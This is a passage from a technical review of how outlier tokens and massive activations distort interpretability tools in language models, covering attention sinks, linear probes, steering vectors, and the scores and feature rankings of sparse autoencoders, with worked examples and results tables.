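The attention map suggests that this head mainly reads the BOS token. In fact, most of its small output comes from the two words.

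Some analysts delete the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights so they add up to 100%. In the example, this gives 50% each to "Rain" and "fell". That correctly shows how the head divides its attention between ordinary words, but it makes a nearly inactive head look fully active. The three contributions have a combined length of at most 0.045, while a head that puts all its weight on ordinary words can reach 1. A useful analysis reports both the division of attention and the length of the output.

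The model also still needs the sink while it runs, even if the sink's value vector is small. Without the BOS token, the weight on each word in the example rises from 1.8% to 50%, so each word contributes about 28 times as much. Cárdenas Piepereit had a related problem when inserting one model's activations into another. Replacing the vector at the first position disrupted attention for the rest of the generated text, so Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the activations at the last prompt token instead.

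Some sinks have non-negligible value vectors and add nearly the same vector in every text. This vector carries little information about the text but still shifts the residual stream. Averaging over heads can hide differences in the size of sinks' value vectors, so the calculation should cover each head separately.

### Probes

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually add L2 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to prevent the probe from memorising its training data. The same penalty formula applies to every weight, although the coordinates differ in scale.

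Suppose one coordinate takes values near ±1,000 and another takes values near ±1. To change the probe's score by 1, the large coordinate needs a weight of 0.001 and the small one a weight of 1. An L2 penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is a million times smaller for the large coordinate. The probe may therefore rely on that coordinate even if its link to the label is weak or accidental.

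*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives this as the reason for standardising activations. Its probe detects answers that a source text does not support. The probe averages a model's activations over the answer, standardises each coordinate, keeps 512 principal components and applies a logistic regression. Without standardising first, the principal components would mostly follow the largest coordinates. Averaging over the answer alone also leaves out the first token of the input.

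The probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 across four models. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random unsupported answer above a random supported one. With all coordinates, the AUROC was 0.786 to 0.851 under the default penalty and 0.886 to 0.900 under a tuned one, so the strength of regularisation matters a great deal. We can't tell from these results how much standardisation contributed, because every run used it.

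Standardisation can also go wrong if the standard deviation is calculated with outlier tokens included. If a coordinate is 1,000 on one token in 128 and varies by about 1 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 88, and dividing by that shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.01. The regularised probe then makes little use of whatever the coordinate encodes about ordinary words. An analyst studying those words should calculate the mean and standard deviation without the outlier tokens.

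There is little direct evidence of how often outlier tokens change a probe's result. Li and Subramani's results suggest that probes can work well despite extreme coordinates. A simple test is to compare accuracy with and without standardisation, and to check how much of the probe's score comes from its few largest coordinates. If the probe depends on them, accuracy on a second data set with a different mix of text lengths and punctuation will show whether their link to the label was real.

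### Steering vectors

Most steering vectors are differences between two averages, so outlier tokens can affect them even if they occur in both groups. In an invented example, an analyst collects 1,000 tokens from polite texts and 1,000 from rude ones, and the true difference between the groups is 0.5 along some direction. Eight tokens in the first group and five in the second are outliers, each with a value of 1,000 on a coordinate at right angles to that direction, where ordinary tokens have a value of 0. The averages therefore differ by 3 on that coordinate, six times the true difference.

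| | Polite group | Rude group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the outlier coordinate | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Average along the concept direction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The resulting vector has length √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04. Its cosine with the outlier coordinate is 3 / 3.04 = 0.99, and its cosine with the concept is only 0.16. If the analyst rescales the vector to length 1 before adding it to the residual stream, as many methods do, the intervention mostly changes the outlier coordinate. A failed steering experiment would then provide little evidence about whether the model represents politeness.

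A difference of three between the counts could easily arise by chance. If outliers occur at random at this rate, the standard deviation of the difference is about 3.6. More data reduces this error slowly. Each group would need about 52,000 tokens before chance differences on the outlier coordinate were typically as small as 0.5. More data will not remove the difference if polite texts really contain more full stops, or are shorter and so have more first tokens per 1,000 tokens.

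How a method selects tokens determines how much outliers can affect it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines a prompt's activation as the average over all its tokens. If every prompt has one outlier and the same length, the outliers cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, but they don't cancel if the lengths differ. With prompts of 20 tokens in one group and 25 in the other, an outlier of 1,000 adds 50 to the first average and 40 to the second. The difference of 10 is 20 times the concept difference in the example.

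*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the other common approach, which calculates the difference separately at each token position and then selects one. Selecting a later position avoids the first tokens, but the analyst still needs to check that position. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that a fixed index often pointed to padding or an end-of-text token, so they switched to the closing bracket after the model's chosen answer.

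Few studies measure how extreme activations affect real steering vectors. The most direct evidence comes from *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). In Qwen2.5-7B, coordinate 458 accounted for 59% of the variance in the residual stream. Two difference vectors, one from examples about ethics and one from examples about morality, had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this similarity to the same extreme coordinates rather than to the related subject matter.

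Those coordinates also made the usual test of whether such a cosine is meaningful uninformative. The test compares the cosine with those between random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations. When a single direction holds almost all the variance, nearly every random draw lies along it. The 95th percentile of the cosines between random directions was 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B, which has no such coordinate. Even a strong similarity would look unremarkable in the first two models, so extreme activations can hide real findings as well as create false ones.

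Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to standardise each coordinate with statistics from text in the same format, excluding sink tokens. The participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations use, shows the effect:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and equals the number of directions if they share it equally. Standardisation raised it from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 43 to 94 in OLMo-3-7B. Before standardisation, Qwen's ratio was 1.0 even though its top coordinate holds only 59% of the variance. This suggests that the dominant direction extends over several coordinates, and that removing only the top one would not be enough.

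Two reasonable corrections can also lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a refusal direction lies within a set of directions related to morality. After standardisation, the value was 0.20, compared with 0.10 for control directions, which suggests a link between refusal and morality. After removing the dominant components instead, it was 0.21, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls, which suggests the opposite. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the measurement needs a different text format or token position in such cases, because neither correction is reliable.

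*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested a robust estimator of the mean for computing steering vectors from corrupted training examples. When the corruption was random, the estimate stayed close to the clean-data result until about 40% of the examples were corrupt. When the corrupt examples all represented another behaviour, the estimator could treat the good examples as outliers. Massive activations also point in a common direction, but they usually affect a much smaller share of tokens, so this result does not show how the estimator would handle them.

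It is also unclear whether extreme activations weaken steering in practice. In their abstract, Li and Subramani link a sharp mid-layer drop in dimension to less effective steering, but the exception described in the main text is DeBERTa-v3-Large, one of the models whose dimension declined gradually. They also measured success by whether a probe changed its classification, not by whether the model wrote different text.

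### A case where the outlier was elsewhere

An extreme coordinate does not affect every measurement on a model. Reblitz-Richardson found that coordinate 788 in Llama-3.1-8B accounted for 32% of the variance at the tokens of a request's text. This raised the concern that it had also distorted the study's measurements of how the model decides whether to refuse.

Those measurements came from a different position, the decision token, which is a control token at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. The coordinate had little influence there. The 95th percentile of the random-direction test was 0.148 before standardisation and 0.114 afterwards, far from the values near 1 that indicate a failed test. Standardisation raised the participation ratio only from 10.2 to 14.2. A correction based on the variance at the other tokens would have been unnecessary at the decision token.

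In OLMo-3-7B, the participation ratio at the decision token was low (14.7) because the activations there varied along relatively few directions, not because a few coordinates were extreme. The largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance. The small number of directions still limited some tests. Directions known to concern morality overlapped less with one another than random directions did, so a low overlap for the refusal direction could not show that it was unrelated to morality.

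The evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and each measurement failure appeared in only one or two of those models. Even so, because massive activations occur at particular tokens, variance shares, norms and participation ratios need to come from the same layer, token positions and prompt format as the result they are meant to check.

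## Checking sparse autoencoder scores and feature rankings

Outlier tokens dominate the variance in the usual score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and change which of its features look important. Delisle and Tan studied both effects in ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. For each model they trained up to five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and, in most runs, the order of the training data.

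The training data were five million residual-stream vectors from the middle of each model, recorded on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, with special tokens such as BOS left in. The SAE computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − μ) + b))

x̂ = μ + c + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Here x is the activation vector, μ the mean of the training vectors, and x̂ the reconstruction. W, b and c are learned. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ of length 1 and a nonnegative coefficient zⱼ. TopK keeps the 64 largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. There are four times as many features as coordinates, which gives 3,072 features for GPT-2.

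### How a good score can hide a large error

In these symbols, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the mean of ‖x − μ‖². Let w be the share of variance along PC1. The error x − x̂ has one part along PC1 and one part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. Dividing each part by the variance in its own directions gives

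total FVU = w · (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) · (content FVU)

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. Without it,

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is 96.85% and the total FVU is 0.443%. Dividing the total FVU by 1 − w, or 0.0315, gives a content FVU of 14.1%, which matches the measured value. The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

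| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs look 180 times better than the Gemma-2-9B SAEs by total FVU, but they have the worst content FVU in the table. Total FVU is therefore almost useless for comparing SAEs across models, although it can still rank SAEs trained on the same activations.

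The SAEs do learn something about the content. A simpler method, which picks the best 64 principal components outside PC1 for each token, misses 36% of the content variance in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen. On the same data, the SAEs miss 14% and 32%.

The size of the understatement also depends on the text. Delisle and Tan evaluated a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths, the longest of which were several passages joined together.

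| Tokens per text | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

First tokens make up a larger share of shorter texts, so the same SAE looks five times as accurate on them even though its content error is slightly higher. The median ratio of content to total FVU also varies among released SAEs for other models. It is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a collection from Google, and close to 1 for several others whose developers excluded special tokens or normalised the activations.

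A reader who knows w can use the formula to correct a published score if the SAE reconstructs PC1 well. An SAE trained without outlier tokens may reconstruct PC1 poorly, and the correction would then be wrong.

Content FVU removes a direction but keeps every token, so it also differs from the error on ordinary tokens. In Qwen, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest norms account for about a quarter of the error outside PC1. A study of ordinary words should therefore report the error on ordinary tokens separately.

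### The most important features recur least

Delisle and Tan measured each feature's importance to a model by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, setting one feature at a time to zero and recording how much the prediction loss rose. They then looked for the same feature in SAEs trained with other seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other SAE. This threshold comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by Paulo and Belrose (2025), who applied it to both the directions an SAE reads from and those it writes to.

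In models with a dominant PC1, important features recurred less often than others. They should have recurred more often, because the model and the data ought to determine them more firmly.

| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% |
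| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the five most affected models, the number without a match ranged from 43.5 to 48.

The problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, sharing rises to 46% for the top 150 features and 60% for the top 300. Across all features, importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. But researchers usually examine the top of a ranking, such as when they trace how a model carries out a task.

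The unstable features are those that partly point along PC1. Delisle and Tan measure this with a feature's alignment, the squared cosine between its direction and PC1. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the normal rate. In each model, 38 to 106 features, about 1% of those in use, have an alignment above that, and at most 2.6% of them recur. Delisle and Tan call them "tiles" because together they cover PC1. A few SAEs also contain one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recur in every run.

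A dominant PC1 is not enough to predict the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 holds nearly the same share of variance as in GPT-2, but the tiles are active almost only at the BOS token and account for less of the total importance.

### Why TopK allows many solutions

Two runs can reconstruct PC1 equally well from unrelated features. For example, suppose PC1 is the first of three coordinates, and an outlier token has the vector (600, 0, 0) after subtracting the mean.

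| Run | Feature directions | Coefficients | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 500 and 500 | 1,000 |
| B | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 500 and 500 | 1,000 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | 600 | 600 |

All three runs reconstruct the vector exactly. In run A, the first feature contributes (300, 400, 0) and the second (300, −400, 0), so the 400 and −400 cancel. TopK limits only how many features are active, so a limit of two or more doesn't favor any of these solutions, and the random starting weights determine which one each run learns. Every feature in run A has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with every feature in run B, below the threshold of 0.7, so none count as shared. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such solutions exist when PC1 is the only signal.

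The example also explains why tiles seem so important. Setting one feature in run A to zero leaves (300, −400, 0), which halves the PC1 signal and adds a sideways error of 400 that was not in the original activation. Measurements of the top 50 features in GPT-2 are consistent with this. Removing only the sideways part of each feature's contribution reproduced 97.5% of the total increase in loss, whereas removing only the part along PC1 reproduced 1%.

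As a group, however, the tiles carry a signal that the model's predictions depend on. When Delisle and Tan removed Qwen's top 50 features together, the loss rose by 5.65 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms). Removing only the features' parts along PC1 raised it by 4.43, and removing only their sideways parts raised it by 1.98. A single tile scores as important mostly because removing it breaks a cancellation, but the group is important mostly because it carries PC1.

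A penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours run C. Since every direction has length 1, the triangle inequality gives

Σⱼ zⱼ ≥ ‖Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ‖

The two sides are equal only if all active features point in the same direction. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK in GPT-2 and increased its strength in steps from 0 to 0.3. Sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 14.8%, 52.1% and 94.9%. The content FVU stayed at 13.9%, and the average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5. TopK SAEs can therefore have reproducible top features without losing accuracy.

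The details fit the example less well. If PC1 were the only signal, the penalty should leave a single aligned feature. Instead, the number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, though 72% of them now recurred in other runs, up from 3%. Real outlier tokens also carry other information, so a feature that points partly along PC1 may be useful for more than PC1.

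The right penalty also depends on the training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with clipped gradients, a penalty strength of 0.3 left almost no active features. Another remedy was to start training with one feature already pointing along PC1, which reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%, but worsened the content FVU from 14.9% to 16.5%.

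Other kinds of SAE fit the same explanation. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features in all eight models tested. BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, had nearly the same problem as TopK. A version of JumpReLU, which keeps only coefficients above a threshold, did too. In GPT-2, a gated SAE shared only 11%. Its penalty does not affect all the parameters that set the coefficients, and penalising the coefficients directly raised the overlap to 98%.

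### Correcting the ranking and testing it on grammar

Researchers can get a more stable feature ranking from an existing SAE without retraining it. Delisle and Tan left out every feature with an alignment of 0.01 or more, which excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. Of the 50 most important remaining features, 77.5% to 96% recurred in other runs.

The new top features have much smaller effects. In GPT-2, their average importance is 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. The correction also excludes the few features that lie almost exactly along PC1, even though they recur in every run. The new ranking therefore covers only features that have little to do with PC1, which makes it right for studying grammar or meaning but not attention sinks.

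A steering test on subject-verb agreement shows whether the new ranking is more useful. In an invented example, the model should continue the prompt "The key near the cabinets" with "is". A second prompt changes the subject to "keys", so the answer should be "are". A control prompt changes only "cabinets" to "cabinet". Delisle and Tan chose five features from a ranking's top 50 and copied their values from the second prompt into the first. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference from one verb to the other and copying from the control prompt left the preference unchanged.

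| Model | Original ranking | Without PC1-aligned features | Without them, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 78.7% |

At normal edit strength, the top features from the original ranking did no better than randomly chosen ones in the first four models, probably because these features are active mainly on outlier tokens. If both prompts start with the same word, the first token's activations are identical, and copying them changes nothing. Doubling the edit strength raised the original ranking's result to only 0.5% in Qwen and did not improve it in GPT-2 or the two Pythia models.

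A second version of the test applied the edits to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Success rose from 0% to 34% in GPT-2 and to 67% in Pythia-1.4B. It stayed at 0% in Pythia-6.9B and fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, from 31.9% to 29.8%, though both of these results come from a single seed. On another task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct name, only GPT-2 improved substantially, from 0.4% to 12.3%. The corrected ranking can find features that the original one misses, but five of them will not necessarily control a behaviour.

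### Where the problem is weak or absent

PC1 is less dominant in the Gemma models and in late layers, and the top features there were already reproducible. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without correction.

However, Gemma is affected under one common shortcut for measuring importance, which multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the loss instead of setting the feature to zero. With this measure, the share of Gemma-2-9B's top 50 features that recurs drops from 92% to 16%.

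Delisle and Tan also tried a different ablation, replacing each nonzero coefficient with another nonzero value of the same feature. Sharing in GPT-2's top 50 was then 83% even with no correction, probably because a tile has similar values on all outlier tokens and swapping them preserves most of the cancellation. In Pythia-1.4B it was still only 27.5%. Setting features to zero therefore causes part of the instability, but how much depends on the model.

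Removing PC1 hardly affected sparse probing, in which a classifier predicts a label, such as the topic of a news story, from 20 SAE features. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on activations without PC1, and average accuracy over four tasks differed by less than one percentage point in every model. The classifier uses the features most closely related to the label, and tiles are rarely among them. PC1 alone gave 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with roughly 35% for random guessing.

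In a test of automated feature descriptions, one language model described when a feature is active, and another used the description to predict the feature's activity in new text. For the top 100 features, removing PC1 before training made these predictions more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Dense features are a separate matter

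Tiles are easy to confuse with dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 10% of tokens and tested whether such features are artifacts of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on the result, which learned almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the activations.

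Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative and it needs two features to cover both directions along a line. In Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, one such pair reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. Other dense features track position in a sentence or help regulate the model's certainty in its prediction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

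Their pair along PC1 resembles the two highly aligned features that Delisle and Tan found in their own SAEs for the same model. The two PC1 directions may differ, though, because Gemma Scope's developers left out the BOS token, which accounts for much of the extreme variance in Gemma.

A tile can be active on very few tokens. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have an extreme norm, and on those tokens about 63 of the 64 active features have an alignment of at least 0.01. Deleting all dense features would therefore leave many tiles in the ranking and discard features that describe ordinary text.

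### What remains unstable

Correcting for PC1 stabilises the top of the ranking, but the SAE's full set of features still varies between runs. Even when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred in another run.

This agrees with earlier work. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. Smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. When nine Pythia SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to describe without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

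A larger study seems at first to contradict the ranking result, because the important features in its data were the reproducible ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

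The difference probably comes from how much weight outlier tokens had. The SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left 10.8% of the variance unexplained, while those of Delisle and Tan left only 0.44% in the same model with a much smaller dictionary. The second figure can be that low only because PC1 dominates the variance, so PC1 must have been far less dominant in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, possibly because they normalised the activations before training. They also removed random groups of features, whereas Delisle and Tan examined the 50 features with the largest individual effects.

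Gerasimov and colleagues found that longer training improves feature stability only up to a point. After ten billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable. But the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. This is the PC1 problem in more dimensions, since the features from each run describe the same region using different directions. In a simulation, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

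*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistent features, argues that careful choices of architecture and training can make SAEs highly reproducible. The penalty experiments support this for the top-ranked features, but stability across the whole SAE can come with less accurate reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable features in ReLU SAEs with a coefficient penalty, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

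Two features can also have similar directions but affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, alongside the number that pass the cosine threshold.

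## Excluding tokens

The simplest way to stop outlier tokens from dominating an SAE, or any other analysis, is to leave their activation vectors out of the data. The model still processes the whole text, including the BOS token, and the analyst then discards the vectors at certain positions. Deleting the tokens from the input instead would change the vectors at all later positions.

### What published SAEs leave out

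Most large collections of released SAEs exclude some tokens from training. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which covers Google's Gemma 2 models, skipped BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, excluded the same three kinds, according to Delisle and Tan. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) put a BOS token in front of every document, then discarded the activations of BOS and end-of-text tokens.

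In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team filters out activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable, but does not state the cutoff. The team found these outliers mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the average of each vector's entries and scale the vector to length 1, both before passing it to the SAE and before computing the error.

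| SAEs | Left out of training | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens | one constant for all tokens |
| Llama Scope | BOS and end-of-text tokens | one constant for all tokens |
| Qwen-Scope | activations with extreme norms | none stated |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | none stated | every vector to length 1 |
| Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs | padding only | none |

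Dividing all activations by one constant makes it easier to transfer training settings between layers, but an outlier 1,000 times as long as its neighbours remains 1,000 times as long. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, it is therefore excluding tokens that protects against outliers, not the scaling.

Studies that use the same software library can still use different tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used SAELens, a library for training SAEs, and excluded BOS and padding positions. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also built on SAELens, but trained on conversations that included the control tokens marking each speaker's turn, and scored those tokens separately. Counting the stored activations is a quick way to check whether a pipeline excluded tokens. If each text has 128 tokens and the pipeline drops the first, there should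 be 127 activations per text.

These choices can make similar SAEs look very different. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, trained and scored with the BOS token included, have a total FVU of 4.7%. A Gemma Scope SAE from the neighbouring layer, with about 82 active features, has an FVU of 20.6% on ordinary text, more than four times as high. The content FVUs are much closer, at 20.8% and 25.7%. The two SAEs also differ in size and training text.

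### How much of PC1 disappears

Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1 on different sets of tokens to test the effect of excluding some. They used 128 texts per model, each cut to at most 128 tokens. The table gives PC1's share of the variance.

| Model | All tokens | Without position zero | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
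| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token in the input | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token in the input | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual BOS token. In Pythia and Qwen it barely changes the share, but a share close to 100% is a poor measure of progress. The ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance is more informative:

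ratio = w / (1 − w)

In Qwen, dropping the first position lowers the ratio w/(1 − w), where w is PC1's share of the variance, from about 770 to 310. It therefore removes about 60% of the variance along PC1, even though PC1's share falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The remaining variance along PC1 probably comes from outliers later in the text. First tokens make up 1.3% of this sample, whereas 1.9% of Qwen's tokens had extreme norms in the previous section's data.

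The ratio also shows how accurate a detection rule has to be. If a rule removed 99% of the variance along PC1 and left the other directions unchanged, the ratio in GPT-2 would fall from 29 to 0.29, and PC1 would hold 22% of the variance. In Qwen the ratio would fall from 770 to 7.7, and PC1 would still hold 88%. A rule that misses one outlier in a hundred may therefore be good enough for one model but leave PC1 dominant in another.

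Gemma's partial improvement fits the earlier explanation that its texts had padding on the left. Adding a BOS token increased the total token count by only 78, so 50 of the 128 texts must already have filled all 128 positions. Only those 50 would have had their BOS token at position zero, so dropping that position would remove 39% of the BOS vectors, which is close to the 38% fall in the ratio. With room for 512 tokens, no text filled the array, so dropping position zero had no effect.

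Running the model without a BOS token does not solve the problem. Without it, PC1 in Llama still explains 91% of the variance after the first position is excluded, probably because later tokens also carry massive activations. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share falls to 9%, but Owen and colleagues found that the model predicts text far worse without the token.

Excluding special tokens also works less well in some models than in others. Delisle and Tan scored released SAEs trained without these tokens. The next table gives the ratio of content FVU to total FVU, which is close to 1 when PC1 no longer dominates the score.

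| Release | Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 1.04 | 1.56 | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.35 |

A ratio of 2.2 means PC1 still explains about 55% of the variance. The cause may be outliers on ordinary words, like those Owen and colleagues found in two larger Gemma 3 models.

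Researchers who exclude only some outlier tokens may wrongly think they have fixed the score. For a released Pythia-160M SAE on 128-token texts, leaving out the first position raised the total FVU from 2.4% to 4.0%. The content FVU was 20.3%, so the total still understated the error by a factor of about five.

### Training an SAE without outlier tokens

Delisle and Tan also tested how excluding outliers affects the SAE itself. They trained SAEs on four models after removing every activation whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median distance. They scored the SAEs on ordinary tokens and on all tokens, and measured each model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations.

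| Model | Training data | Content FVU, ordinary tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all tokens | 13.6% | 13.7% | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 | without outliers | 13.4% | 7,687% | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | all tokens | 22.9% | 22.1% | 3.20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | without outliers | 22.8% | 185% | 3.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | all tokens | 19.8% | 19.8% | 3.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | without outliers | 19.5% | 2,427% | 3.77 |
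| Qwen-2.5-7B | all tokens | 27.8% | 32.3% | 2.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | without outliers | 34.3% | 25,329% | 2.87 |

On ordinary tokens, exclusion made almost no difference in three of the models and made the Qwen SAE worse, for unclear reasons. Exclusion therefore does not reliably improve an SAE, even on the tokens it keeps.

Measured over all tokens, the error is enormous. An FVU above 100% means the reconstruction is worse than using the mean. The GPT-2 model's loss rises by 1.21, which multiplies its perplexity by 3.3. However, the size of the error is a poor predictor of the rise in perplexity. Qwen has by far the largest content error, but its perplexity is multiplied by only 1.4.

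To see how the error can become so large, suppose an outlier token has the vector (600, 0, 0), where the first coordinate is PC1. An SAE trained only on ordinary tokens may have no feature along PC1, but a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) partly matches the vector. If the SAE's encoder and decoder use the same direction for this feature, its coefficient is 0.6 × 600 = 360, and the reconstruction is (216, 288, 0). This misses 384 of the 600 along PC1 and adds an error of 288 in the second coordinate.

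If ordinary vectors have a sideways length of about 10, their squared length is about 100, while the outlier's squared sideways error is 82,944. One such token in every hundred would then raise the content FVU by more than 800 percentage points. Several partly matching features can also overshoot together, making the error longer than the original vector. This may be happening in GPT-2, where the total FVU reaches 353%.

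If an SAE's reconstruction lacks the massive activations of outlier tokens, predictions at later tokens also suffer. Many attention heads stay almost inactive at later tokens by attending to the outlier's fixed key. Without the massive activations, that key changes, and the affected heads add unwanted content even at positions that the SAE reconstructs well.

### Recalculating the mean

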